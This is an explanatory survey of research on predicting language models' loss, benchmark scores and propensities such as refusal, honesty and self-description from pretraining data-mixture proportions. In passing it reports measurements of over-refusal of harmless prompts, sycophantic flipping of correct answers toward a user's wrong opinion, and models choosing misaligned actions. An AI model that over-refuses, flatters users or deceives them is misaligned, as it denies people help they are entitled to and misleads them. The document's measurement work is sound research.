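# Predicting a language model's behaviour from the proportions of its pretraining data

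## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its developers choose the text it learns from. Suppose a developer wants a model that refuses nearly all requests for help with a crime and hardly any harmless ones. The developer can't set a refusal rate directly in the training run, only the shares of web text, code, forum posts and perhaps a small portion of documents about AI. Developers already use these shares to forecast how well a finished model will predict text. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results and look for the mixture with the best forecast. It is much less clear whether the same procedure can forecast how often a model refuses, tells the truth or describes itself in a certain way.

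### Training stages and mixtures

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous, mostly fixed body of text token by token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. It has no settled habit of answering requests and may well follow a question with another question.

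Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations in supervised fine-tuning, and on pairs of better and worse answers in preference optimisation. Both stages use far less text than pretraining. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes for Olmo 3 7B, a model with public training data: 4.05 terabytes for the main part of pretraining, 3 gigabytes for supervised fine-tuning and 810 megabytes for preference optimisation.

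Developers sort pretraining text into domains, which are sources or topic groups whose shares they can set. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses five broad domains to compare published models: web, code, books, reference works and academic text. The mixture proportions are the domains' shares of the training tokens. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents them as non-negative weights k₁, …, kₙ that sum to one. The training text then has the distribution k₁P₁ + … + kₙPₙ, where Pᵢ is the distribution of text in domain i.

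Because the weights sum to one, raising the weight of code means lowering the weight of something else. A mixture might contain 60% web text, 20% code, 15% forum posts and 5% documents about AI. If the developer raises code to 30% and keeps the other three in the same ratio, web text falls to 52.5%, forum posts to about 13.1% and documents about AI to about 4.4%. Any change in the model's behaviour might then come from the extra code or from the smaller share of forum posts, so "the effect of more code" is defined only relative to the data that the code replaced.

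Shares also give only coarse control over the data. Every document within a domain is equally likely to be selected, as Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*. A developer who doubles the forum share to get more courteous refusals therefore also doubles the amount of abuse.

### Validation loss and perplexity

Validation loss is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. For example, if a model gives the three tokens in "the cat sat" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each conditional on the tokens before it, the negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and the loss is their average, 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exactly 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at every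 step.

Now suppose a model trained on a different mixture gives "sat" a probability of 1/4. The loss drops to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2, although "sat" may still not be the model's most likely guess. Even a slight change in the probability of any held-out token affects the average loss.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model is able to do. A propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

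P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A rescales the result so that it peaks at one. The curve is a hill. A model can have too little of the tendency or too much.

Refusal is one such behaviour. A model's tendency to refuse should be above some lower limit for a request for a nerve agent recipe and below some upper limit for a question about how to kill a Python process, and many requests lie in between. So a developer cannot simply choose the data mixture that produces the most refusal, as they can choose the one that produces the lowest loss.

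In practice, most researchers report a simpler measure called a behaviour rate, which is the share of responses to a fixed set of prompts that show the behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on which situations the test includes and can confuse propensity with capability. For example, a test that counts working malware gives the same result for a model that cannot write it and a model that can but declines.

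### How researchers measure the three outcomes

To measure a refusal rate, a researcher samples full answers to a set of prompts and has a judge, usually another language model, label each one. The judge needs a definition of refusal, because the line between refusing and complying is not always clear. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) labels answers to 11,000 prompts using a rubric with four kinds of refusal (direct, redirecting, selective and correcting) and five kinds of compliance. Human and model labels agreed closely on a sample of 100 answers, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.934. This suggests that a model can label refusals reliably, at least when the rubric is this explicit.

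The choice of prompts matters more, because the success rate of harmful requests alone does not distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. Researchers therefore often also measure the over-refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In the fine-tuning experiments of *DataRx* (2026), reductions in the success rate of harmful requests generally came with more over-refusal.

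A base model does not take requests, so *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests it by giving it the opening of a harmful text and recording whether it continues. The paper tests the model again after standard instruction tuning, and a third time after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, which can weaken safe behaviour. One data mixture therefore has several rates of harmful output, and a forecaster has to say which stage the forecast is for.

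Honesty is harder to define because a false answer can have more than one cause. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and a model whose training data lacked the relevant fact will be less accurate without being dishonest. Honesty is whether a model's assertions match what it otherwise treats as true, so a well-informed model can still be dishonest by telling users what they want to hear. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. Even a badly informed model can be well calibrated.

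Common tests do not separate a model's tendency to deceive from its lack of knowledge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the honesty items in one widely used collection with a question about whether the sky is often blue, where "Yes" counts as the honest answer. A model might answer "No" because it tends to deceive or because it is too small to have learned about the sky. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, has the same weakness when researchers score only accuracy.

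*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) separates the two, at least for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It starts from multiple-choice exam questions and keeps only those that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are reordered. It then adds a user's wrong opinion. The sycophancy rate is the share of the kept questions on which at least one such opinion flips the answer. A drawback of using this method to compare mixtures is that each model's rate would be based on a somewhat different set of questions, because models trained on different data would answer different questions correctly.

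One way to measure how a model describes itself is to give it a personality questionnaire. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called TRAIT, which covers the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) together with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each question offers four responses, two high on the trait and two low, and the score is the share of high responses the model chooses when the prompt tells it that it is an AI. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides items for 28 propensities, each asking the model to pick one of three actions in a scenario. A check of these items shows that such scales are still coarse. When a second language model judged which levels of a trait each item suited, it matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items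 and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

A model's answers about itself may not match its behaviour. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that portray users of AI chatbots as exploiters. The training lowered the copies' scores on a questionnaire about trust in people, but they sent more money than the original model did in a game where a player can send money to a stranger and hope for some of it back. In an Olmo model, the training reduced the amount sent, so the mismatch may be particular to Qwen. The Qwen result is still reason enough to treat questionnaire answers and behaviour as separate outcomes.

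The other approach is to study statements about what the model is. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured the probability of continuations of "As an AI language model, I don't have", a familiar way to begin a denial of feelings. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability was still near zero, although the experimenters had expected pretraining text from the chatbot era to instil the denial. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then multiplied the probability by roughly 200. A regression fitted to Olmo base models would therefore have had almost nothing to explain for this statement.

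### Three difficulties

Behaviour rates are noisy. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) trained three small Turkish models with the same recipe and data, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The models failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on an identity test.

Behaviour rates are also thresholded, because a judge marks each answer as a yes or a no. The probabilities inside a model can therefore shift somewhat without changing the rate. The rates are only loosely related to loss, since two models can predict held-out text equally well and still respond differently to the same request.

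### What researchers have fitted so far

Many formulas, known as mixing laws, predict loss from mixture proportions. Work on data mixtures usually targets held-out loss, according to the surveys by Chen and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares its own formula with four earlier methods, including the exponential law from *Data Mixing Laws* and RegMix, a regression fitted to many small models.

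Researchers also fit functions that predict benchmark scores from data proportions, and at least one developer uses such fits in production. For the models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), engineers trained swarms of about 60 proxy models, which are small stand-ins for the final model. Each proxy was trained on a different mixture of more than 50 groups of data. The engineers then fitted how the proportions affected downstream capabilities.

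As of December 2026, no published work appears to fit a formula that predicts a language model's propensities, such as its refusal rate, honesty or self-description, from the proportions of its pretraining mixture. The closest work is a regression by Liu and colleagues, which predicts the benchmark scores of 92 published base models, including their TruthfulQA scores, from size, design and data. Its TruthfulQA predictions missed by 2.29 percentage points on average, compared with 2.75 when it used only model size and token count, and 3.72 for guessing the median score.

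That is a real gain, but TruthfulQA scores depend on both honesty and knowledge, and the web-text feature that the regression selected came from the models' unprompted output, not their documented recipes. Liu and colleagues also trained small models on 30%, 50% and 90% web text, which scored 28.9%, 28.4% and 28.0%. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these runs are weak evidence either way.

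Other studies address parts of this question. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) fits curves for truthfulness and stated dispositions, but against model size. Ceron and colleagues find a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those of the resulting models across eight policy issues, but they compared existing models and did not vary the mixture. Kumar and colleagues varied the share of antisocial documents in fine-tuning, and found that the model's stated beliefs about users shifted when such documents made up 1% of the tokens. Tice and colleagues come closest in design, since they changed the AI-related text in pretraining and measured how often the models chose misaligned actions, but they compared a handful of conditions and fitted no curve across a range of shares.

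## Regressions from mixture to loss

Training a large model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so developers forecast the loss from small runs. Most follow the same procedure, which Chen, Murray and colleagues break into three steps in *Olmix* (2026). They developed their version while choosing the pretraining data for the Olmo 3 models, and tested many of the choices that earlier papers had left unexplained.

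### The procedure

The developer first draws random mixtures, often from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares. The draws are best centred on the natural mixture, where each domain's share is proportional to its size, so that a tiny source rarely gets a larger share than it could fill in a large training run. The developer then trains one small proxy model on each mixture and measures its loss. This swarm of proxies yields a table in which each row lists one proxy's shares and loss.

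Next, the developer fits a regression to this table. The regression predicts loss from a list of shares, even for a mixture on which nobody has trained a model.

The last step is to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss and train the large model on it. The search usually needs limits. If code makes up 5% of the available text but 40% of the chosen mixture, the large run may have to repeat each code file eight times, and heavy repetition makes models worse. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore cap each domain's share according to how much text it contains.

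They also found that large models did better on a mixture chosen with a mild penalty for departing from the natural mixture than on the one with the lowest predicted loss. A mixture can have a low predicted loss because its loss really is low or because the regression has underestimated it, and a search over many mixtures will find some of these underestimates. This problem would be worse for an outcome noisier than loss.

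### The exponential law

The best-known formula for the regression comes from *Data Mixing Laws*, by Ye and colleagues. They began with only two domains, GitHub code and web text, and trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures. When they subtracted a constant from the loss and took the logarithm, the results fell on a straight line against the domain's share. With more domains, the formula becomes

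L_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j).

Here L_i is the validation loss on domain i, and r_j is the share of domain j in the training data. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i sets the scale of the rest. Each t_ij describes how strongly training on domain j affects the loss on domain i.

Suppose c = 2 and k = 1, one domain has t = −1.5, and all the others have t = 0. When that domain's share is 0.1, the loss is 2 + exp(−0.15), or about 2.86. At 0.3 it is about 2.64, and at 0.5 about 2.47. Each increase of 0.2 in the share removes about 26% of the remaining loss above 2, so the gains shrink as the share grows.

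The shares sum to one, so extra code always replaces other data, and only the differences between the t values are meaningful. Ye and colleagues read a negative t_ij as a sign that domain j helps with domain i, but that reading needs care. In the example, adding 1.5 to every t and multiplying k by exp(−1.5) leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the helpful domain now has t = 0 and the others have t = 1.5. Chen, Murray and colleagues drop k from the formula because it is redundant in this way.

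Ye and colleagues chose this formula from four candidates. They fitted each candidate to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and tested it on eight others. The exponential law's average error in predicting the loss on those eight was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text. Guessing the midpoint of the observed range gave errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105. Another candidate did about as well as the exponential law but needed more coefficients.

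For a validation set that contains several domains, the predicted loss is a weighted sum of the domain losses. As text shifts from one domain to another, each domain's loss can only rise or only fall, but the sum can be lowest at a balanced mixture. When a validation set's composition is unknown, Ye and colleagues fit the weights as additional coefficients, so the validation text does not have to come from any of the training domains.

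Ye and colleagues combined three fits to predict the losses of larger models. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, used one curve to extrapolate each run to more training steps and another to extrapolate to a larger model, and then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A billion-parameter model trained on the mixture this method recommended matched the final loss of one trained on the default mixture after 73% of the steps. The predicted losses were somewhat too low, which they attributed to the two extrapolations.

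### RegMix

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, predicted validation loss on Pile-CC, the web text in a public collection called the Pile, without committing to a formula. They trained 512 proxy models, each with a nominal one million parameters and a billion tokens, on mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. Training all 512 took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with a billion parameters.

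Researchers have compared linear regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, to gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts mixtures by a series of cut-offs, such as web text above or below 30%, and assigns one predicted loss to each group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The resulting model can capture interactions that nobody specified beforehand, but it needs data from many training runs to find them.

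The main test used 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens from a mixture that was not in the regression's training data. Larger models have lower losses overall, so Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared only the predicted and actual order of the mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the trees and 0.88 for linear regression. For models the size of the proxies, the trees reached 0.98 on unseen mixtures. Chen, Murray and colleagues noticed that RegMix used the same mixtures to decide when to stop adding trees and to report performance, so these figures may be slightly too high.

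Using more proxies improved predictions more than training each one for longer. With the same total computation, 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 trained on 0.8 billion each. *RegMix-D* (2026) gets more data from each run by recording the loss at several points during training, and it predicts each value from the one before.

To search for a good mixture, Liu, Zheng and colleagues predicted the loss for a million random mixtures, which takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The model trained on this average mixture had a lower loss than any of the 64 test models.

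They also had to decide which loss to minimise. In the 64 large models, loss on Pile-CC had the strongest correlation with most benchmarks, close to 1 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. They had expected loss on Wikipedia to track benchmark scores best, since it is clean text and many benchmarks draw on it. They suggest that loss on web text predicts scores well because web text covers so many topics. They had already left out benchmarks whose scores fluctuated a lot, so the result applies to fairly stable measures of capability. They did not measure refusal or honesty, and there is no particular reason to expect loss on general web text to track either.

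### The dispute over the form of the law

Liu, Zheng and colleagues argued that domains interact in ways too complex for simple laws. They plotted each domain's loss against its own share in the small runs. For a domain of mathematics problems, the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but for web text and most other domains they were much messier. This is good evidence against any law that predicts a domain's loss from that domain's share alone. We can conclude little from it about the exponential law, which uses all the shares at once.

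Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, tested the exponential law, which they call "log-linear". They trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of two to seven domains, with 9 to 40 mixtures for each combination. On average, the law accounted for about 99% of the variation in loss (R² of 0.991). They also checked the errors of a related linear law for signs of interactions between domains and found no large ones.

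The 0.991 measures how closely the law matches the same runs that set its coefficients, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. With three domains, the law has four free coefficients per loss and only ten mixtures to match. Chen, Hu and colleagues also found that the law fitted the loss on books poorly in mixtures of books and C4, a filtered web collection, with an R² of 0.558. That loss began to rise once the share of books passed a certain point, but with two domains the exponential law can only rise or only fall. The law also fitted less well when they fine-tuned a model on mixtures of nine instruction tasks, with an average R² of 0.888. Individual tasks ranged from 0.977 for writing summaries to 0.662 for labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

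A good fit did not always produce a good mixture, either. When Chen, Hu and colleagues used the method with ten full training runs, its mixture beat equal shares in four of the six combinations. With all seven domains, its perplexity was 1.6 points higher than with equal shares, and they suspect that ten runs were too few.

Chen, Murray and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between studies to the number of proxies used. They divided web text into 24 topics and fitted several kinds of regression to between 25 and 118 proxies. With 25 proxies, a sum of power laws predicted held-out mixtures best. From 75 proxies upwards, the exponential law was best, and at 118 its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the measured values. Even 118 proxies were too few for the boosted trees. RegMix used 512 proxies for 17 domains, which suits trees, while Ye and colleagues used 20 mixtures for seven domains,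 where a formula with few coefficients has the advantage.

A later comparison fits this explanation. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* reuses the 64 large models from RegMix, some for fitting and the rest for testing. With so few runs, the trees had an average relative error of 6.48%, close to the exponential law's 6.99%. The error was 2.21% for an additive law from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), in which the loss above a floor is one divided by a sum of powers of the shares. The ranking depends partly on the measure, though. The exponential law's absolute error was 0.059, close to the additive law's 0.052 and less than half the trees' 0.136.

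The best result in that comparison, 1.53%, came from a formula that the paper derives from a theory of why domains interact. The theory treats knowledge as a long list of skills. Common skills, such as grammar, appear in every domain, while each rare skill belongs mostly to one domain. A model can hold a limited number of skills, and training selects those that reduce the loss most. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills more valuable, so they displace rare skills from other domains. A second term in the formula describes how well the model learns the skills it holds, which depends on how much text from the domain it has processed. The formula needs five coefficients per domain, compared with 19 for the exponential law on the same 17 domains.

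Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, model interactions with a term for each pair of domains. Across 52 published models, they estimate that code and science, and code and mathematics, help more together than separately. But those models' mixtures differ along only two main directions, so the data can't cleanly separate one pair's effect from another's.

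The choice of formula may matter less than the argument suggests. In *EvoDuet* (2026), an automated search for better programs modified an exponential law by adding a correction for each domain's own share. On a test with five domains, the resulting formula had a held-out R² of 0.9971, compared with 0.9969 for the reference solution.

### The size and number of proxies

A swarm is only useful if mixtures rank similarly on small and large models. Chen, Murray and colleagues checked this by training proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. They measured bits per byte, the negative log-probability of a correct answer divided by its length, averaged over 52 tasks. The rank correlation with the large models was 0.73 for proxies of one million parameters and above 0.89 for proxies of 15 million or more. RegMix reported excellent results with a "1M" proxy, but Chen, Murray and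 colleagues found from its public code that the model was closer to 15 million parameters by their own way of counting.

Even when the rankings of mixtures at two scales correlate well, the top-ranked mixtures can differ. Ye and colleagues found that the ranking changes with model size and training length, so they extrapolate the loss for each mixture separately before comparing them. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that as models grow, the best mixture consistently shifts towards more knowledge-heavy text and less mathematics and code.

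Chen, Murray and colleagues also measured how many proxies a developer needs. They repeated the procedure with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, and with swarms of one to five times m + 1 proxies, where m is the number of domains. The error depended on the multiple but hardly on m, so the number of proxies needed grows in proportion to m. Earlier researchers had assumed that it grows with the square of m. The linear rule is plausible for the exponential law, which has m + 1 coefficients per outcome without k. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxies, or 54 for the 17 domains of RegMix and 75 for their 24 topics. By that rule, the Laguna swarm of about 60 proxies should have had over 150.

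Both findings mean that a swarm for refusal would require much more compute. A model of 15 million parameters can barely write a coherent paragraph, so its refusal rate could not be used to predict a large model's. The developer would need dozens of proxies large enough to understand a request, and would have to post-train each one. The factor of three also comes from an outcome with little noise. In an ordinary regression, if the random error in each measurement doubles, the developer needs about four times as many runs to estimate the coefficients equally precisely.

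The way text is divided into domains also affects what a regression can predict. *GEM* (2026) compares divisions by fitting the RegMix regression to 205 mixtures and checking how well it ranks 51 others by loss. Even if a division's shares predict loss well, no regression on them can separate the effects of polite refusals and abuse when both are in the same domain.

### Why loss is easy to fit

These regressions work partly because validation loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3. The average over a million tokens then has a standard error of about 0.003, or somewhat more because tokens in the same document are related. In the three-domain experiment of Ye and colleagues, guessing the midpoint missed the loss on web text by about 0.1, so this sampling noise is much smaller than the differences the regression has to predict.

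A refusal rate is also an average, but over far fewer items. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 20%, its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take 160,000 prompts, each with an answer to generate and judge. More prompts also would not reduce the differences between training runs, like those between the three Turkish models.

Loss is also continuous, but behaviour rates are only partly so. If a new mixture raises the probability that a model refuses a certain prompt from 0.30 to 0.35, the refusal rate over many sampled answers rises by five percentage points. If the developer records only the model's most likely answer, the rate for that prompt stays at zero until refusal becomes the most likely answer, then jumps to one. Averaging over varied prompts smooths out these jumps, unless many prompts jump at the same data proportion. Rates near zero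 are also a problem. On the programming test HumanEval, 55% of the models that Hamidieh and colleagues studied solved no problems. A standard formula based on model size and training tokens predicted the share of problems solved worse than always guessing the mean (R² of −0.11), but had an R² of 0.41 for bits per byte.

Behaviour rates most clearly lack the direct link to training that loss has. Pretraining minimises the average loss over the mixture, which is the sum of the domain losses weighted by their shares, and validation loss is nearly the same quantity on new text. A refusal rate is not part of that sum, so pretraining affects it only through what the model learns from text. Post-training then changes it again with data that the pretraining shares do not describe. The Olmo models' denials of feelings, for example, came almost entirely from fine-tuning.

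A base model's loss on text that shows a behaviour, such as several thousand written refusals, does have all three properties. The exponential law could fit this loss reasonably well, since the validation text does not have to come from a training domain. But a mixture that makes written refusals more probable in a base model will not necessarily make the finished assistant refuse more often, so a developer would have to test that separately.

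## Regressions from mixture to benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Of the outcomes other than loss that researchers have predicted from data mixtures, benchmark scores are the most similar to behaviour rates. Both are shares of responses that a grader marks yes or no, and pretraining optimises neither directly. If developers can predict scores, that is some reason to think they could also predict behaviour rates, such as how often a model refuses requests.

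A developer can either predict the loss from the mixture and then convert that loss into a benchmark score, or fit the score to the mixture directly.

### From mixture to loss to score

Researchers predict benchmark scores through loss because loss falls steadily even in the smallest models, while those models score no better than chance on most benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their models needed more than 5 × 10²⁰ operations of training to score above chance on most benchmarks, which left three usable points for fitting a curve from compute to score.

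The second step, from loss to score, also takes little compute to fit, because every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) has both a loss and a score, so one training run supplies many pairs. On a fixed data mixture, a regression fitted to models of up to 3 billion parameters predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 5% and 10%, respectively. These errors are relative, so a 10% error on a score of 50 is five points.

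For varying mixtures, Chen, Huang and colleagues developed a version called FLP-M. If the loss on code rises while the loss on general text falls, the average can stay the same although the model has become worse at programming. FLP-M therefore predicts separate losses for mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general text. When a developer spends an amount of compute C_G on general text and C_C on code, the predicted loss on domain D is

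L_D = ((C_G + C_C)/T)^α · (C_G/A)^β · (C_C/B)^γ,

where T, A, B and the three exponents are constants to fit. With total compute fixed and a code share of r, this is proportional to (1 − r)^β · r^γ. If β is −0.03 and γ is −0.01, for example, the loss is lowest at 25% code. The exponential law cannot produce such a minimum for a single domain's loss when there are only two sources. But with a negative γ, the formula gives an infinite loss at 0% code. A developer who wanted to know what happens when documents about AI are left out entirely would need another formula.

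A small neural network then turns the five losses into a benchmark score. Chen, Huang and colleagues fitted both steps to models of 0.12 to 1 billion parameters, trained on code shares from 0 to 50%, and to one 3-billion-parameter model trained on 30% code. They predicted the scores of 3-billion-parameter models at the other five shares and of a 7-billion-parameter model at 30%. Most errors were within 10%, but those on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 20% to 30%. TriviaQA scores rose from below 12 to over 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the team had trained no models of intermediate size.

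An error of 10% could easily be larger than the difference between two mixtures, so a better test is whether the method finds a good mixture. For models with a billion parameters, it predicted that 1% code would be best for RACE, a reading test, and 22% for ARC, a set of science questions. Models trained with those shares scored higher on the corresponding benchmark than models trained with any of the six original shares. This is encouraging, but the search varied only the share of code.

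*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* uses the same two steps with five domains: English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge-heavy text. Its law, CAMEL, predicts the loss of a model of size M trained on mixture r as

L(r, M) = C + Σ_i K_i / ((Σ_j t_ij r_j)^α_i · M^β_i).

The law treats each dataset as a blend of underlying topics. The share of topic i in dataset j is t_ij, so the inner sum is the amount of topic i in the whole mixture. More text on a topic or a larger model reduces that topic's contribution to the loss. The second step is a logistic curve,

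Accuracy = C_b + A_b / (1 + exp(k_b · L + B_b)),

where L is now a list of losses on different validation sets and k_b gives each loss a weight. On a test with four options, C_b might be 0.25 and A_b 0.75, so that accuracy rises from guessing to perfect as the weighted loss falls.

For each of 14 benchmarks, the researchers fitted this curve to 80 checkpoints and tested it on 20 other checkpoints, where its predictions were close to the real scores. An accurate fit needed more than 200 validation sets. A formula with over 200 weights can match 80 scores in many ways, so only the 20 held-out checkpoints count as evidence. Even those would be an easy test if they came from the same training runs as the other 80, since neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

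They also used CAMEL to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. The resulting model's weighted average score on seven benchmarks was 0.532, compared with 0.519 for the exponential law's mixture and 0.496 for one designed by hand. The exponential law's mixture would have been slightly ahead without HumanEval, a benchmark of only 164 problems on which CAMEL's mixture scored 0.451 and the exponential law's scored 0.353. CAMEL's advantage over the hand-designed mixture was larger and spread across more of the benchmarks.

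This experiment also covered a narrow range of mixtures. The researchers changed only the last 20 billion tokens of training, and raised or lowered the share of one domain at a time by a fifth. A law fitted to such small changes may not hold for a mixture with, say, three times as much code.

### Fitting the score directly

Chen, Huang and colleagues also fitted their loss formula directly to benchmark scores, but the predictions were highly inaccurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) defends direct prediction. In its experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. It reports that this was more accurate than predicting loss first and then estimating accuracy from it.

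The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of formula. Chen, Huang and colleagues modelled accuracy itself as a power of compute, which would eventually exceed 100%, while a power law for the logarithm of accuracy levels off. Either way, developers cannot choose a mixture using a law that predicts scores from the training budget alone.

A Gaussian process is a more flexible regression that assumes similar mixtures have similar scores. It predicts a score for an untried mixture, with a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the mixtures already tested. Bayesian optimisation uses the predicted score and the uncertainty to choose the next mixture to test, favouring those where either is high. *DUET* (2025) applies Bayesian optimisation to fine-tuning data and treats each measured score as the true value plus random noise. Behaviour rates can naturally be treated the same way.

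*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to choose preference-optimisation data for models that Thomson Reuters adapted from open-weight Qwen models. It started from ADMIRE-BayesOpt, an existing method in which model size is an input to the Gaussian process, so that runs on a small model, which take less compute, inform predictions for a large one. The search began with random mixtures on the small model, then chose both mixture and model size for each new run, and finished with runs on the large model alone.

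The target was the geometric mean of scores on several in-house tasks, which rises more when a model improves on a task where it is weak. For example, a model with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has a geometric mean of 0.3. Raising the lower score by 0.1 brings the mean to 0.42, but raising the higher one by 0.1 brings it to 0.32.

The chosen mixture scored 0.70 on this target, compared with 0.20 for a hand-tuned mixture. It also had the highest average score across all the validation tasks, including some that the search had not optimised. The scores are standardised, so these figures are not percentages of correct answers. They show that the search found a better mixture, but not how accurately the Gaussian process predicted scores for untested mixtures. On the large model, the best mixture for the small model would have done worse than the hand-tuned one.

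The search may not have optimised safety, since its description does not list refusal or safety among the in-house tasks. Chen, Parker and colleagues measured safety afterwards and found that training on a selected preference mixture raised a "Safety & Values" score by 4.52%, while coding fell by 2.92% and writing by 3.29%. But this compares the model before and after the training stage, so it cannot separate the effect of the proportions from that of preference training in general.

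Some of the finished model's safety scores also improved while others fell. The larger Thomson model scored higher than the Qwen model it started from on political neutrality (97.3 versus 51.5), but lower on robustness (60.3 versus 66.7) and adversarial testing (93.4 versus 95.9). These scores reflect every later training stage too. A regression fitted to a single combined safety score would hide such differences.

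The Thomson search is still a useful precedent because measuring a refusal rate would involve similar work. For each mixture, Chen, Parker and colleagues had to train a model, generate full answers and have other models grade them. They describe a dense search at full scale as prohibitively expensive, even though they varied only post-training data. A search over pretraining mixtures would cost far more per run.

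### Predicting scores and ranking mixtures

Many benchmark scores do not follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. On most of these tasks, a developer who fitted the usual curve to small models would have had no good reason to trust its predictions for larger ones.

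The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on a collection of code in several programming languages. A formula that predicts scores from a single loss may therefore not hold across mixtures, which supports using several losses, as FLP-M and CAMEL do.

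Even small differences in method can change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in the data from Gadre and colleagues, who used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in a second set of models. Lourie and colleagues relied on just these two projects, and they allow that better methods may make predictions more reliable. The 39% figure therefore reflects current practice on one set of tasks.

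One reply is that developers rarely need to predict a score exactly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out that much of model development consists of comparisons, such as judging which of two training corpora is better. Suppose three mixtures have predicted scores of 50, 55 and 60 and actual scores of 40, 44 and 47. Every prediction is at least ten points too high, but a developer who chooses the mixture with the highest predicted score still picks the best one.

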